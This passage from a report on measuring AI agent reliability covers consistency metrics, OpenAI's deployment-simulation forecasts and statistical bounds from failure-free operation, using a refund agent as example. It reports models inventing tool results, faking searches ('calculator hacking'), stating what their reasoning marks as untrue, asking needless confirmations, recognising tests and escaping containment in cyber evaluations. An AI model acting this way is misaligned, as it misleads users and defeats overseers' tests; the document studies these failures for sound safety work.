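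| Robustness | Faults in tools; changes of data format; rewording of the request (three scores) | Accuracy under the disturbance divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| | Both together (the Brier score) | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
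| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations, graded 0.25, 0.5 or 1 |

The outcome score distinguishes the two refund agents. The first has p = 1 on most tasks and p = 0 on the rest, so it scores 1. The second has p = 0.9 on every task and scores 0.64. An agent that approves the same refund in only three of five attempts scores 0.04 on that task. The score measures repeatability, not success, so an agent that fails every time also scores 1.

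Calibration and discrimination both matter to a deployer who wants to send doubtful cases to staff. An agent that reports 90% confidence in every case and succeeds in 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the deployer choose which cases staff should check. That requires discrimination, which means the agent is less confident in the cases it gets wrong than in those it gets right.

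Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and the Brier score into an overall figure, but they leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. Their combined safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of the violations)

This formula can also hide them, because an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a grave violation in 1%. The researchers advise treating any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit. A deployer who follows this advice should look at the two parts of the score separately.

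### What the reliability tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA contains 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and pays refunds, so it is close to the retailer's case. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also gave each agent five rewordings of each request, made its tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of its data, and asked it after each task how confident it was.

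Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in every run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs.

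Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. This is a problem for a refund desk, where customers describe the same fault in different words. Calibration, the match between an agent's confidence and its actual success rate, has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, how well that confidence separates the agent's successes from its failures, has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than their predecessors. A retailer that plans to route cases by the agent's confidence should therefore test discrimination on its own cases first.

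The newest models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation for every model was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a charge or refund.

Tests can be faulty. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was much higher on those 26 than on the full set. Calibration also improved, because an agent no longer looked overconfident when it was right and the answer key was wrong. A deployer that writes its own tests needs to check the answer keys as carefully as it checks the agent.

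Five runs per task is also few. An agent with a 10% chance of failing each run will succeed in all five 59% of the time, so it would look perfectly consistent on more than half its tasks. The study used one harness for each benchmark and a language model to judge violations. Where possible, the researchers also set the models' temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero. They acknowledge that an agent tuned for accuracy may need more randomness and be less reliable than their results suggest.

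Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum scores before an agent moves from a pilot into full use, and higher ones if nobody reviews its work. They do not say what the minimums should be or test whether agents with higher scores cause fewer incidents once admitted. Their results support the narrower claim that accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring reliability directly.

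### Replaying past conversations

A benchmark measures behaviour on tasks that somebody chose. To predict how often a model will misbehave in use, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start from what users actually wrote. Their method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. They draw a random sample of conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
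2. The candidate model, which the company has not yet released, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. For each known kind of misbehaviour, a second model with fixed instructions grades the replies. The share it marks as bad is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader examines replies from real use, and the researchers compare the two rates.

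In their notation, r(X → Y) is the rate of some misbehaviour when model X continues conversations held with model Y, and r(X) is the rate when people use X. They use r(X → Y) to estimate r(X).

The team at OpenAI applied this to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, of which eleven concerned forbidden content, such as harassment, and nine concerned misleading conduct and related behaviour, such as inventing a tool's result. The analysis was retrospective for the three earlier releases, but for GPT-5.4 they fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

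However, the researchers settled on the forecasts they used only after the model's release. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation after the release and registered a second set on 20 April. They first looked at the outcomes from 12 to 26 March on 21 April, so they made the forecasts without knowing the results. The final comparison was not entirely blind, because they later found and corrected two errors in the figures for the methods they were comparing against.

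### How accurate the forecasts were

Tests most easily predict whether a type of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with *challenging prompts*, a standard OpenAI test made from past user messages that had provoked misbehaviour. Among the 13 forbidden-content categories whose real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

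These 13 cases come from three successive releases, and only four of them concern GPT-5.4. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were in the extremism category, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test, so the test could not indicate any change. Without that category, the simulation would be right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. If small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. The simulation still does better in both comparisons, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

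Predicting the actual rate is harder. In OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a forecast of 10 incidents per 100,000 replies would mean a real rate of about 7 or 15. Some errors were far larger. The table below gives incidents per 100,000 replies for the six categories in which the GPT-5.4 forecast differed from the previous model's real rate by a factor of about two or more.

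| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming experiences in the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Writing that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
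| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the method's best result. The simulation predicted a threefold rise almost exactly, while someone who assumed that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor would have missed it. The last row is the worst error. It concerns *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had carried out a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, and the rate rose when the simulation had predicted a fall. If a refund agent wrote 500 replies a day, the forecast rate would mean one such incident about every 118 days, but the real rate would mean one about every six days.

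The simulation did not clearly outperform the assumption that the previous model's rates would stay the same. It came closer to the observed rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the statistical test did not support the claim that it was better (p = 0.66). The score penalises a forecast more heavily the less probable it made the observed count, so common misbehaviours have the most influence on it. The simulation's gain on invented tool results almost cancelled its loss on untrue statements, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. Compared with challenging prompts, the simulation was closer in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not regard this as confirmation, because they had corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

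Williams and colleagues point out that in categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous rate did in 8 of 11. This comparison favours the simulation because it includes only categories where assuming no change must be badly wrong, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be. In the table above, where a large change was forecast, the rate moved in the predicted direction in four cases and in the opposite direction in two.

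The researchers traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. When they had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations, which removes any change in what users write, the large errors remained. With a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect a difference in the software that generated the replies and say they have since fixed it. If they are right, later forecasts should be better, but this still needs to be tested on another release.

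The audit for unknown misbehaviour has a shorter record. The researchers show that it would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before release. This was the only significant new type of misbehaviour they knew of in this period, and it was common enough to be fairly easy to find. Their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new types. They conclude that any new type occurs in fewer than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming that the audit catches anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

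### Whether the model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass every test it recognises and then behave differently in use. Using GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify transcripts as tests or real use. They also searched the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for statements that it was in an alignment test and, more broadly, for any reasoning about how people oversee or grade it.

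| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Writes that it is in a test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting the scoring) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

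The separate copy identified nearly every traditional test, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named as the solution. It could barely tell simulated deployment from real use. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

How often a model voices suspicion depends heavily on the scenario, and the 26.8% mostly reflects one test, which gives the model a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. That test produced about 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming transcripts, and the model wrote that it was being tested in 44% of them. In all but one of the other 14 scheming tests, the figure was 4% or less.

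None of these measures directly shows how much awareness changes behaviour. A model might recognise a test and act no differently, or recognise it without mentioning it in writing. The researchers also had another model rate, from 0 to 100, how far reasoning about oversight influenced each decision. The average rating was 50 in the scheming tests, 73 in the reward-hacking tests and below 0.1 in both real and simulated use. These ratings are a model's judgements of written reasoning, but they give a deployer reason to doubt good results from an obviously artificial test. GPT-5.2 itself had begun the simulated conversations in this comparison, and a new model that takes over another model's conversation might find more signs that something is unusual.

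The retailer's easiest precaution is to build tests from real orders and customer messages. An agent can readily tell that a customer called "Test User 1" who demands a refund of exactly 200.01 dollars is part of a test.

### Simulating an agent's tools

The main forecasts concern chat, where the candidate model only has to write the next reply. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which depends on the state of a file or database that has since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to prevent. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity evaluations in which agents got past their containment and affected real systems.

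Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the tools. They took about 120,000 coding sessions that OpenAI's employees had run with GPT-5.4 and had the newer GPT-5.5 redo the final stage of each. Whenever GPT-5.5 called a tool, the simulator made up the response. To make these responses realistic, the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that point in the session, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

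The researchers then showed another model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judging model chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of this help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%. When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real sessions. In the forecast for GPT-5.5, most kinds of misbehaviour were more common than with GPT-5.4.

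This part of the study shows that the simulation is realistic, but not that its forecasts come true, because the paper does not report how GPT-5.5 behaved afterwards. The evidence of realism is also limited, because the same model, GPT-5.4, both imitated the tools and judged the results, and a plausible response may still be wrong. For example, an imitation payment service might plausibly accept a duplicate refund that the real one would reject, or reject one that the real one would accept. The sessions were OpenAI employees' programming work, which differs from a refund desk in its users, tools and the kind of damage an agent can do.

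### A version for outsiders

Few deployers have a developer's archive of conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the misalignment rates in those replies with the rates in real use.

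The forecasts were rougher but still informative. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of their forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That accuracy is enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to set a refund cap.

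Outsiders usually cannot see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misleading conduct across the five models from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without seeing the model's reasoning.

WildChat did worst in the six categories closest to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task or inventing a tool's result. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger there than in the other categories. The six make up most of the misleading-conduct group, so they must have calculated this figure differently from the average of 3.6, which leaves the exact ratio unclear. The weakness is not surprising, because about two-thirds of the conversations contain at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello.

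The same method can compare models from different developers. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any misbehaviour. For the 11 models that appear in both rankings, the order almost perfectly matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misconduct. Ordinary chat may reveal something about behaviour when the stakes are high, or both methods may mostly measure general quality; Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. A retailer could use such a ranking to shortlist models, but should not take it as evidence that the top model is safe with a payment tool.

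### What a deployer can claim from such tests

Unlike most outside auditors, the retailer has a record of its own refund cases. It could replay last month's cases through a new model, with a simulated payment service, before any customer uses it. This would be quicker than shadow mode, but nobody has yet shown that the method works as well on one company's refund cases as on ChatGPT's traffic.

If it does, the replay could support a claim such as "this version makes common mistakes less often than the last one, on cases like last month's". The retailer should replay the cases through both versions and compare the two simulated mistake rates, so that any constant bias in the simulation cancels out. Repeated runs could also support the claim that the agent usually reaches the same decision on the same case, and runs with reworded complaints could support the claim that its decision seldom depends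 on the customer's phrasing.

A claim about the size of losses needs a margin for error. The retailer expected to lose 240 dollars a day with an employee approving large refunds, and its tolerance was 300. If the real error rates were 1.5 times the tested ones, which was the typical error in OpenAI's forecasts, the loss would be 360. To allow for that, the retailer would need a plan with an expected loss of 200 dollars or less. That margin would not cover a forecasting error like the one on calculator hacking, so the first weeks of use should include enough audits to detect one.

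Replaying past cases also cannot show how an agent will handle new customers, products or tools. If the retailer gives its agent an email account for the first time, no past case will show the agent sending an email to the wrong person. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about a model with markedly new capabilities. Their main forecasts exclude ChatGPT Enterprise, programs that call the models through OpenAI's API, the Codex coding agent and every conversation with an attached file. These exclusions cover much of what a deployer would use an agent for.

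Deliberate attacks also need separate tests, because Rabanser and colleagues exclude them from their measures and a random sample of past customers will contain few skilled fraudsters.

Rare failures are the hardest to rule out. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and the retailer, at 500 cases a day, would need 400 days to collect 200,000 cases. A replay with no leaked addresses is some evidence that leaks are uncommon, but how low a rate it supports depends on how many cases were replayed and whether future cases resemble them.

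## How much a record of safe operation proves

After a trial, the retailer can estimate the rate of common mistakes by dividing the number of failures by the number of cases. The trial will probably include no serious privacy breaches, and the same calculation would then give a rate of zero, which is hard to believe. Statisticians who assess nuclear protection systems and self-driving cars have worked out what a record with no failures supports under stated assumptions. Their examples are mostly calculations, which justify basing a claim about a failure rate on a record but don't show that deployers who make such claims have fewer incidents.

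### The bound from a record without failures

Suppose the refund agent commits a serious privacy breach with the same probability p in every case, and that no case affects another. It gets through one case without a breach with probability 1 − p, and through n cases with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after n clean cases, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

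(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 3,000 trial cases without a breach, the breach rate could therefore still be as high as 0.1%. At 500 cases a day, that rate would mean one breach every two days on average. The retailer would have spent 120 days collecting those 3,000 cases at 25 a day. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the retailer would need 3 million clean cases, or more than 16 years of work at full volume. A single breach among the 3,000 cases would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

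The 95% confidence attached to this bound means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The confidence level describes how demanding the test was. It is easily misread as a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, but that probability also depends on what the retailer had reason to believe before the trial.

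Researchers at the RAND Corporation applied the same formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars do no worse, a maker would need them to drive 275 million miles without a fatality. Strigini (2021) calculates that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night.

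### From a clean record to a forecast

The retailer may care less about the rate itself than about whether next month will pass without a breach. To forecast that, it needs a *prior*, which is a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before it sees the record. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaged over all those rates, the chance of n clean cases is

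∫₀¹ (1 − q)^n dq = 1/(n + 1)

The chance of n + m clean cases is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by the chance of n clean cases gives the forecast:

P(next m cases are clean, after n clean cases) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

When m equals n, the result is about one half. After 3,000 clean cases, the retailer would have an even chance of handling another 3,000, or six days at full volume, without a failure. Its chance of a clean month of 15,000 cases would be only 17%. Its chance would be 95% for about the next 158 cases, or a third of a day.

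A uniform prior implies that, before any testing, the agent has a 50% chance of leaking data in more than half of its cases, which is a strange belief for a prior that looks neutral. A retailer that has removed the export function from the agent's account has reason to expect a lower rate. Suppose the retailer is 50% confident that this makes a leak impossible, and spreads the other 50% evenly over all rates. The chance of a clean month then rises from 17% to 99.97%, although the agent has handled no more cases. The increase is so large because the 3,000 clean cases nearly rule out high leak rates, which held almost all of the probability that the retailer had spread evenly.

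The retailer had an argument for the first half of this prior but none for the second. It chose the even spread for convenience, and the result depended largely on that choice.

### Stating only the beliefs one can defend

*Conservative Bayesian inference* removes this temptation. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence can justify. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs leads to the least favourable conclusion.

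For the refund agent, that means keeping the 50% confidence that a leak is impossible and finding the worst way to distribute the other 50%, which is to put it all on a failure rate of about 1 in 6,800. An agent with that rate would have a 64% chance of getting through the 3,000 trial cases without a leak, so the problem might well go undetected in the trial, but it would have only an 11% chance of getting through the next 15,000.

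| Belief before the trial | Chance of a clean month after 3,000 clean cases |
|---|---|
| Every rate is equally likely | 17% |
| 50% that a leak is impossible; otherwise every rate is equally likely | 99.97% |
| 50% that a leak is impossible; otherwise the worst case | 65% |

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to a self-driving car. Its makers aim for a fatality rate 100 times lower than human drivers have. Before any road testing, an assessor is 90% confident that they have achieved it. This confidence might come from simulations and checks on a simple backup system that can stop the car. The assessor wants to be 95% confident, after n miles without a fatality, that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

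The least favourable prior has two points. It puts the 90% exactly on the makers' target, because an even safer car would be more likely to produce a clean record. It puts the remaining 10% just above the human rate, because a car that only narrowly misses the requirement is the hardest unsafe car to detect. The assessor's confidence after the test is then

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

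where θ is the prior confidence in the target, ε is the target rate and p is the rate the assessor wants to rule out. The following table gives the published results for the car. The last column applies the same formulas to a refund agent whose developers aim for at most one breach in 100,000 cases, while the retailer wants to claim at most one in 1,000.

| Basis of the claim | Miles without a fatality | Refund cases without a breach |
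|---|---|---|
| Classical bound, no prior | 275 million | 3,000 |
| Conservative method, 90% prior confidence in the target | 69 million | 755 |
| Conservative method, 10% prior confidence in the target | 476 million | 5,190 |

Good evidence from before the trial can thus replace about three-quarters of the testing, while a weak prior makes the conservative method require more testing than the classical one. No amount of testing can support a claim of a rate below the developers' target, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates. Failures also greatly increase the testing required. To claim a rate of about 0.4 fatal events per 100 million miles after one fatality, an assessor with a uniform prior would need 1.15 billion miles, and one using the conservative method with 90% prior confidence would need 3.88 billion.

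The result depends on whether 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similar systems that passed similar checks and turned out to be free of safety faults, but deployers of AI agents have little such history. In other fields, systems developed and checked at great expense have still had serious faults. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1-in-67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy it. The retailer should therefore repeat the calculation with several values of θ and see whether its decision changes.

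The assessor also has to redo the calculation for each question. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for one question, such as whether the rate is below a limit, is not the worst for another, such as what the average rate is. Reusing the same prior will make the assessor's answers too optimistic.

### Widening exposure as evidence accumulates

If nobody can prove a system safe before using it, the obvious course is to use it a little, watch, and then use it more. Bishop and colleagues call this *confidence bootstrapping*. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that they consider the practice inevitable because any claim of very high safety may be wrong. They calculate how fast the exposure may grow.

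The assessor first states a prior probability that the system has no fault that could cause the mishap. After a period of clean operation, the conservative method gives a *confidence horizon*, the amount of further operation over which the chance of no mishap stays above a chosen level. The horizon is a fixed multiple of past operation. The table shows the prior needed for several multiples, and the horizon each would give the retailer after 3,000 clean cases.

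| Horizon, as a multiple of past operation | Further cases, and days at full volume | Prior needed for a 95% chance of no mishap | Prior needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 600 (about 1 day) | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 3,000 (6 days) | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 15,000 (30 days) | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 30,000 (60 days) | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 300,000 (600 days) | 95% | 99% |

In the last row, the prior is practically as high as the confidence it is meant to support, so the clean record adds almost nothing. A clean record helps most with modest extensions, and for long forecasts an assessor has to rely on what was known before operation began.

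Suppose the retailer's engineers can defend a 92% prior that the agent's restricted account makes a database leak impossible. The retailer could then proceed in stages. The first stage has no earlier record behind it, so the prior alone supports it and guarantees only a 92% chance of no leak. If it passes without one, the chance of no leak over each later horizon is at least about 95%:

1. The agent takes 25 cases a day for 30 days. If these 750 cases are clean, the horizon is 3,750 cases.
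2. The agent takes 125 cases a day for the next 30 days, which uses up exactly those 3,750. If they are clean too, the total is 4,500 and the horizon is 22,500.
3. The agent takes all 500 daily cases. The horizon covers the first 45 days, and each clean day extends it.

If the retailer had gone straight from 25 cases a day to 500, the horizon after the first month would have covered only seven and a half days. The total risk of a leak across all stages is at most 8%, because there is a 92% chance that a leak is impossible.

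Bishop and colleagues give a similar schedule for test cars. If prior confidence in a very low accident rate is 80% and the required chance of no mishap is 90%, past operation justifies three times as much further operation. The maker could run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Those 13 car-months would justify another 39, or 4.3 months for the nine cars.

Steady growth shortens the horizon in calendar time. If a maker adds cars at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of elapsed time. With a multiple of k, total operation can grow to k + 1 times its present amount, so elapsed time can grow by a factor of only √(k + 1). When k is 5, a year of clean operation supports about another 1.45 years, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size. The retailer's horizon would also shorten if it kept adding tasks to the agent's workload.

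This form of the method needs a real chance that the system is free of the relevant fault. Bishop and colleagues consider that plausible for a simple safety monitor on a vehicle in a mine or factory, but not for a complete self-driving system on public roads. At the refund desk, the method suits the payment service's 200-dollar limit or the missing export function, because engineers can inspect and test these exhaustively. It does not suit the model's judgement about which customers deserve a refund, because nobody could defend a belief that errors there are impossible.

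An assessor can instead start from a belief that the failure rate is below some very small number. Bishop and colleagues point out that if this number is 1 in 1,000, even a billion clean cases can't support a claim of a better rate without other evidence. Under either approach, one mishap destroys the confidence on which the schedule depends. That is reasonable if the mishap is an early database leak, but absurd if it is a refund that is ten dollars too high.

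### When cases resemble each other

The calculations so far treat each case as an independent test, but failures often come in clusters. A car may make several mistakes in a row in bad weather, and the refund agent may mishandle every return in one week because a supplier has changed its order codes.

For example, if the 3,000 trial cases consist of 300 kinds of complaint, and the agent treats every complaint of one kind the same way, the retailer has in effect run 300 tests. The bound is then about 1%, ten times higher than before.

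*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) analyses the case where an assessor only suspects such dependence. Its model has two unknowns, the overall chance x that a run fails and the chance λ that a failure follows directly after another failure. The runs are independent if λ equals x, and failures cluster if λ is greater. The assessor assigns a probability to each possibility, and the conservative method again takes the worst prior consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs.

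In one of their examples, an assessor is 75% confident that a protection system fails in at most 1 in 100,000 demands, and wants to claim at most 1 in 10,000. If the assessor is certain that runs are independent, every clean run raises confidence. With some suspicion of clustering, confidence rises at first but eventually falls, even though no run has failed, because a very long clean record is also what one would expect from an unreliable system that fails in rare, long bursts. Salako and Zhao add other possible explanations for a clean record, such as tests that are too easy or a checking procedure that misses failures. In some scenarios, a few failures would leave the assessor more confident than none.

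Confidence does not collapse in this way if the system may be free of faults, but it still has a ceiling of approximately θ/(θ + φ), where θ is the prior confidence that there are no faults and φ is the prior probability that failures cluster. With the 70% confidence that Salako and Zhao use for a nuclear protection system and, say, a 10% probability of clustering, no clean record, however long, could raise confidence above 87.5%.

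Cases can also differ in difficulty. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) compares two language models that each win about half the time overall. One usually wins on 23 of the prompts and the other on about 20 different ones, but these consistent differences don't show in the average. The paper also concludes that testers can't estimate the pass rate on the worst prompt from one run per prompt, which is the rate that matters when a single failure would be serious.

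*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components, accounts for such differences by keeping separate evidence for each situation. For a vehicle, the situations might be the eight combinations of rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night. The method estimates reliability in each, then weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs. Herd, Kelly and Trapp report that, for a system that detects people and vehicles in images, this reveals weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single failure rate hides.

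The retailer could do the same with languages. If only 30 of its 3,000 clean cases were in Spanish, the breach rate for Spanish cases could still be as high as 9.5%. If Spanish cases then grew to a fifth of the workload, the overall breach rate could be about 2%, even though the agent had not changed and its record was still perfect.

### What the operating data leave out

A clean record means that nobody noticed a failure. If the retailer's audits detect only half of all privacy breaches, 3,000 apparently clean cases support an upper bound of 0.2% on the breach rate, or up to one breach a day at full volume.

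Once a failure occurs, the level of detail in the records also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. The paper compares an assessor who knows only that a failure occurred with one who knows which type it was. As long as there are no failures, both need the same amount of operation to reach 95% confidence.

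In one comparison, after a single failure, the assessor who knew the type of error needed about 1,000 times as many further clean decisions as the other assessor to recover the lost confidence. Under a weaker set of prior beliefs, that assessor could never recover it. Those beliefs allow that a good monitor might practically never make one of the two types of error, so a single error of that type becomes overwhelming evidence that the monitor is not a good one. This is a worst-case result with an extreme prior, and a deployer should not take the factor of 1,000 as typical. But it shows that an assessor using a method designed to be cautious can still be overoptimistic because the log doesn't record the type of each error.

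Interventions also leave a gap in the data. Salako and Muhammad observe that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not prove that braking was necessary. Similarly, when an employee rejects one of the agent's refunds, the retailer avoids a possible loss but does not learn whether the refund would have been wrong. Unless someone investigates a sample of the rejected refunds, the log will measure the combined performance of the employee and the agent.

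### Carrying evidence across a change

All this evidence comes from one version of a system in one setting. If the retailer replaces the model, it will want to use the old record to support the new agent. Zhao and colleagues calculate when this is justified. They add one more prior belief, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version of the car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. The last column of the table again scales the problem to the refund agent, which has handled 755 clean cases.

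| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed | Further clean refund cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | about 200 |
| 80% | 170 million | about 1,900 |

With 80% confidence, the new version needs more testing than the old one did in total, even though the assessor has extra evidence. This is because the old version had its own 90% prior, based on checks before the road test. The assessor has only a belief about how the new version compares with the old one. If the retailer repeats the original checks on the new model and can again defend a 90% prior, it needs 755 clean cases, well below 1,900. Repeating the tests before a change may therefore save more time than arguing that the change is harmless.

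An extremely long record of safe operation can also become less useful for assessing the next version if the assessor suspects that version might be worse. The better the old version's record, the more likely it is that the old version was exceptionally safe, and the more easily the new one could fall short of it. As the old record grows, the calculated amount of new testing required falls at first, then rises.

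The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to a new city. For the retailer, the equivalent is opening the refund desk to customers in another country.

### Whether the methods carry over to AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply these statistics to language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the chance that a model completes its next n tasks without failure, with the tasks drawn independently from a stated pattern of use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats every run as an independent trial and extrapolates from stress tests to predict failures in sustained operation. Both make the assumptions that are hardest to defend for an agent in use.

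Attackers pose the most serious problem. The formulas assume that future cases will follow the same pattern as past ones, but an attacker chooses the case. For example, a particular sentence might always make the refund agent reveal another customer's address. If no honest customer happens to write it, the agent could complete 3,000 cases without a breach. Once somebody posts the sentence on a forum, the breach rate depends on how many people copy it. The earlier record accurately measured only how often customers triggered the weakness by accident, so deliberate attacks need separate tests.

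Ordinary tasks shift as well, and an agent's memory can link its cases, because one mistaken exception may influence the next hundred decisions.

Model updates limit how much evidence can accumulate. If a developer changes the model every 30 days, the retailer can collect at most 15,000 cases per version. Unless the retailer can justify carrying over evidence from earlier versions, even a month with no breaches supports an upper bound on the breach rate of only 0.02%, or one breach every ten days. Bishop and colleagues similarly regard their basic statistical model as valid only between upgrades for cars still under rapid development.

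Similar retailers that use the same version of a model can pool their records if they also have the same tools and restrictions and a similar mix of cases. If 100 of them each have 3,000 clean cases, the combined 300,000 are enough for a bound of about 1 in 100,000 on the breach rate. But a faulty update would reach all 100 shops at once, so an average of one breach per shop per year might mean 100 breaches on the same afternoon. No shop could rely on the others' clean records as protection against such an update.

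### What a deployer may still infer

These problems weaken forecasts more than descriptions of the past. After its trial, the retailer can truthfully record that a particular version handled 3,000 cases between two dates, and that auditors checked every email and found no breach. It can add that a breach rate above 0.1% would probably have shown up if the cases were independent. It should not extend these claims to attacks, new products or the next version without further evidence.

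A failure is easier to interpret. If the retailer claims at most one database leak in a million cases and sees one in the first 3,000, either the claim is false or something with a probability of about 0.3% has happened. The retailer doesn't need a sophisticated prior to decide to stop the trial.

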